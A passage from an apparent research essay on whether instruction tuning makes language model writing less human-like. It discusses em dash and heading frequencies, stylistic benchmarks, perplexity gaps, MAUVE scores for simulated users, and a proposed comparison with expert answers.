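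This is because a few features dominate the averages. The tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human texts did, and that ratio alone makes up more than 80% of the sum of the model's ratios. In an ordinary t-test where 23 features stay the same and one changes by an amount $D$, the mean change is $D/24$. The standard error is also $D/24$, because the single change supplies all the variation. The t-statistic is therefore exactly 1, and the p-value is about 0.33, however large $D$ is.

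A test on the logarithms of the ratios would reduce this problem. Comparing each feature across the 1,000 texts from each model would be even better, because it would show which features changed. The Mistral pair also compares a version 0.3 base model with a version 0.2 tuned model. The study therefore gives little evidence that tuning leaves style unchanged.

The paper's evidence that base models also differ from human writing is more useful. The Llama 3.1 base model used "delve into" 178 times as often as the human texts. Mahapatra attributes much of the divergence to the prompts, which all asked for analytical essays, whereas the human reference texts covered many genres. Headings and phrases such as "in conclusion" are more common in essays than in text as a whole, so even a model that imitated human essays perfectly would use them much more often than the reference texts.

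### Six dimensions of style

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, avoid that problem by comparing texts of the same kind. They split human texts from many genres in two, gave a model the first 500 words of each and compared its continuation with the real second part. They placed each text on six dimensions, such as narrative versus non-narrative, that linguists derived from 67 grammatical features. Their baseline was the difference between the two parts of the human texts.

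In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had the best overall score, and its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two human halves. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, was also close to human style. Most other models shifted in the same directions. For instance, they wrote more informational and less conversational text, and spelled out references that human writers left to the context.

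When the researchers compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with another version, they found the largest differences in fiction and only small ones in press and academic texts. This fits the idea that tuning pulls a model towards one kind of writing, which the press and academic texts already resembled.

Base models weren't always better. GPT-3.5 in completion mode, which the researchers use as a rough stand-in for a base model, scored well at one sampling temperature and very badly at another. No base model worked properly in Czech, so the Czech results can't show what tuning changed. Even the best tuned model in Czech was about as far from human style as the worst models were in English.

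The prompt also affects style. Replacing a short instruction with ChatGPT's long standard one changed GPT-3.5's style considerably with no further training. Some of the style that people attribute to fine-tuning may therefore come from the instructions a company adds to every conversation.

Because the benchmark measures average shifts, a model could match the human average on every dimension while all its texts were nearly alike. Milička and colleagues recognise that such uniformity would be a failure, but their overall score wouldn't detect it.

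### Developers move style in different directions

If following instructions required a particular change in style, models from different developers should change in the same way. Em dash use is a simple counterexample. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve tuned models from five developers to write essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes.

| Source | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
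|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1, base model | 0.5 |
| Llama, two tuned models | 0 |

All these models follow instructions, but some use about three times as many dashes as the human essays and others use none. Tuning removed the few dashes that Llama's base model used, which moved it further from the human average. Headings and bullet points almost disappeared from every model's essays when Freeburg asked for plain paragraphs without formatting, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 dashes per 1,000 words.

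Developers can also adjust this habit. Freeburg notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had responded to users' preferences by changing how often ChatGPT uses the dash. The number of dashes therefore appears to depend on training choices rather than a fundamental limit.

The evidence on tuning is narrow, because only the Llama comparison includes a base model, and that model's rate is based on a few dashes in ten texts. The human sample is also small. Its essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1 dashes per 1,000 words, so a rate of 10.6 would be normal for some writers, though it looks unnatural when millions of texts on every subject share it.

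### How predictable human text looks to a model

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, expressed roughly as the number of equally likely options for each next word. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's perplexity on its own text with its perplexity on human text from the same conversations. For base models, the two were nearly equal. For tuned models, perplexity was very low on their own text and much higher on human text.

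Unlike the probability-quality tradeoff, which uses the base model's probabilities, this test uses each model's own. Let $p$ be the human distribution and $q$ the model's. The difference between the two log-perplexities is then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{human}} - \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{own}} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p) - H(q).$$

The gap grows when the model fails to produce things people write and when its writing is less varied than theirs. Suppose people continue a sentence with the word $a$ 70% of the time and with $b$ the other 30%.

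| Model | Probability of $a$ | Perplexity, own text | Perplexity, human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.70 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Narrowed | 0.99 | 1.06 | 4.01 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The narrowed model shows the same pattern as the tuned models. Equal perplexities don't prove realism, since the coin toss also has equal perplexities but doesn't match human writing.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much variety models lose through tuning, but not how far their output is from human text. They computed the effective number of next words a model chooses between, averaged over its texts. Tuning reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

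Yang and colleagues also found that a base model's choices narrow in a similar way when its answer begins with a few words typical of an assistant. They suggest that tuning steers models towards predictable kinds of text that the base model could already produce. If so, much of the drift is a change in the kind of text the model writes, which the developer may have wanted.

### When the task is to imitate people

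When a model is asked to imitate people, following the instruction means writing as people do, so human text is clearly the right reference. Kang and colleagues asked models to play the human side of a conversation, as developers do when they test chatbots on simulated users. They compared the results with real human turns using MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model leaves out kinds of text people write or adds kinds they don't. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of conversations, while the tuned models scored substantially lower.

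One experiment shows how adherence can interfere with realism when a model treats background facts as instructions. The simulated user had a list of private wishes for a trip, and the other speaker opened by asking how things were going. The human participant answered and said thanks, and the base model did much the same, but the tuned model immediately asked for recommendations that met several of the wishes. On average, tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

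Kang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model by having a base model propose several replies and a tuned model pick one without rewriting it. The combination's MAUVE scores were almost the same as the base models'. In the comparison of larger models, its sequence of moves in a set of booking conversations, such as asking for or giving information, was closer to human behaviour than that of any single model. Tuned models can therefore judge which reply fits a conversation even when the replies aren't written in their style.

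### What should an assistant's answer resemble?

Most uses of an assistant have no such obvious reference, because people rarely write a patient, complete reply to a stranger's question within seconds. A web page that contains a question may continue with a joke, another question, an advertisement or a wrong answer. An assistant that reproduced these in their natural proportions would be realistic but of little use.

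Some distance from web text is therefore intended. Let $p_{\text{web}}$ be the distribution of what follows a question on the web, and suppose a share $s$ of it consists of good answers, with distribution $p_{\text{good}}$. For any assistant $q$ that gives only good answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{web}}) = \log\frac1s + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{good}}).$$

This is the earlier formula for pass-or-fail rewards, with the web in place of the base model. The first term is the distance that the request requires. The second is the extra distance from how people write when they answer well. If a fifth of web continuations are good answers, the first term is 1.6 nats, and an assistant that imitated good human answers perfectly would still have a total variation distance of 0.8 from web text. A detector could recognise most of its answers as atypical of the web, even though people could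 have written all of them.

The texts in Anand and colleagues' study are different, because people also write news articles, essays and short stories. A user who asks for a news article presumably wants something that reads like one, so an assistant's role can't fully justify a detection rate of 98.5%. The choice of human texts for comparison is still debatable. The stories came from a Reddit forum for writing exercises, and someone who asks for a story may want a better one than the forum's average.

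Developers may also want less variety than people show. Kang and colleagues point out that instruction training aims to give an assistant a single, consistent voice. Such a voice would naturally be compared with many answers from one person, not with answers from many people. By that standard, a fixed tone would not make the output less realistic, but using the same three-part structure for every question might, since a good writer adapts the structure to the question.

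### Comparing assistants with experts

None of these studies compares tuned models with experts who answered the same questions. Such a comparison would estimate the formula's second term, the part of the distance that the request doesn't explain. Both groups would need the same prompts, and their answers would need to be similar in length. Each question would also need several answers, because one expert answer can't show how much good answers vary.

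Suppose a new detector could distinguish an assistant's answers from web text 99% of the time, but from expert answers only 60% of the time. The total variation distance would then be at least 0.98 from web text and at least 0.2 from expert answers. This would suggest that most of the distance from web text was intended, although a better detector might find a larger distance from expert answers. If the detector were 95% accurate in both comparisons, the assistant's answers would also be at least 0.9 away from expert answers, and its role would no longer explain its style.

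The same comparison should include the base model. Its output may be closer to web text than the tuned model's but further from expert answers, because it often doesn't answer the question. If so, instruction training would have made the answers more natural by the standard that matters to the user, even though every measure based on web text showed a loss.

Researchers could also score the expert answers with the reward model used in training. If the assistant's answers already score higher, further training on that reward would probably make them less like the experts' answers, perhaps by making them longer or adding more headings than any expert would use.

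The experts would have to write without AI help. If their answers contained AI-generated text, an assistant could look natural only because people had started to write like it. Milička and colleagues warn that even recent base models may have learned from other models' output.
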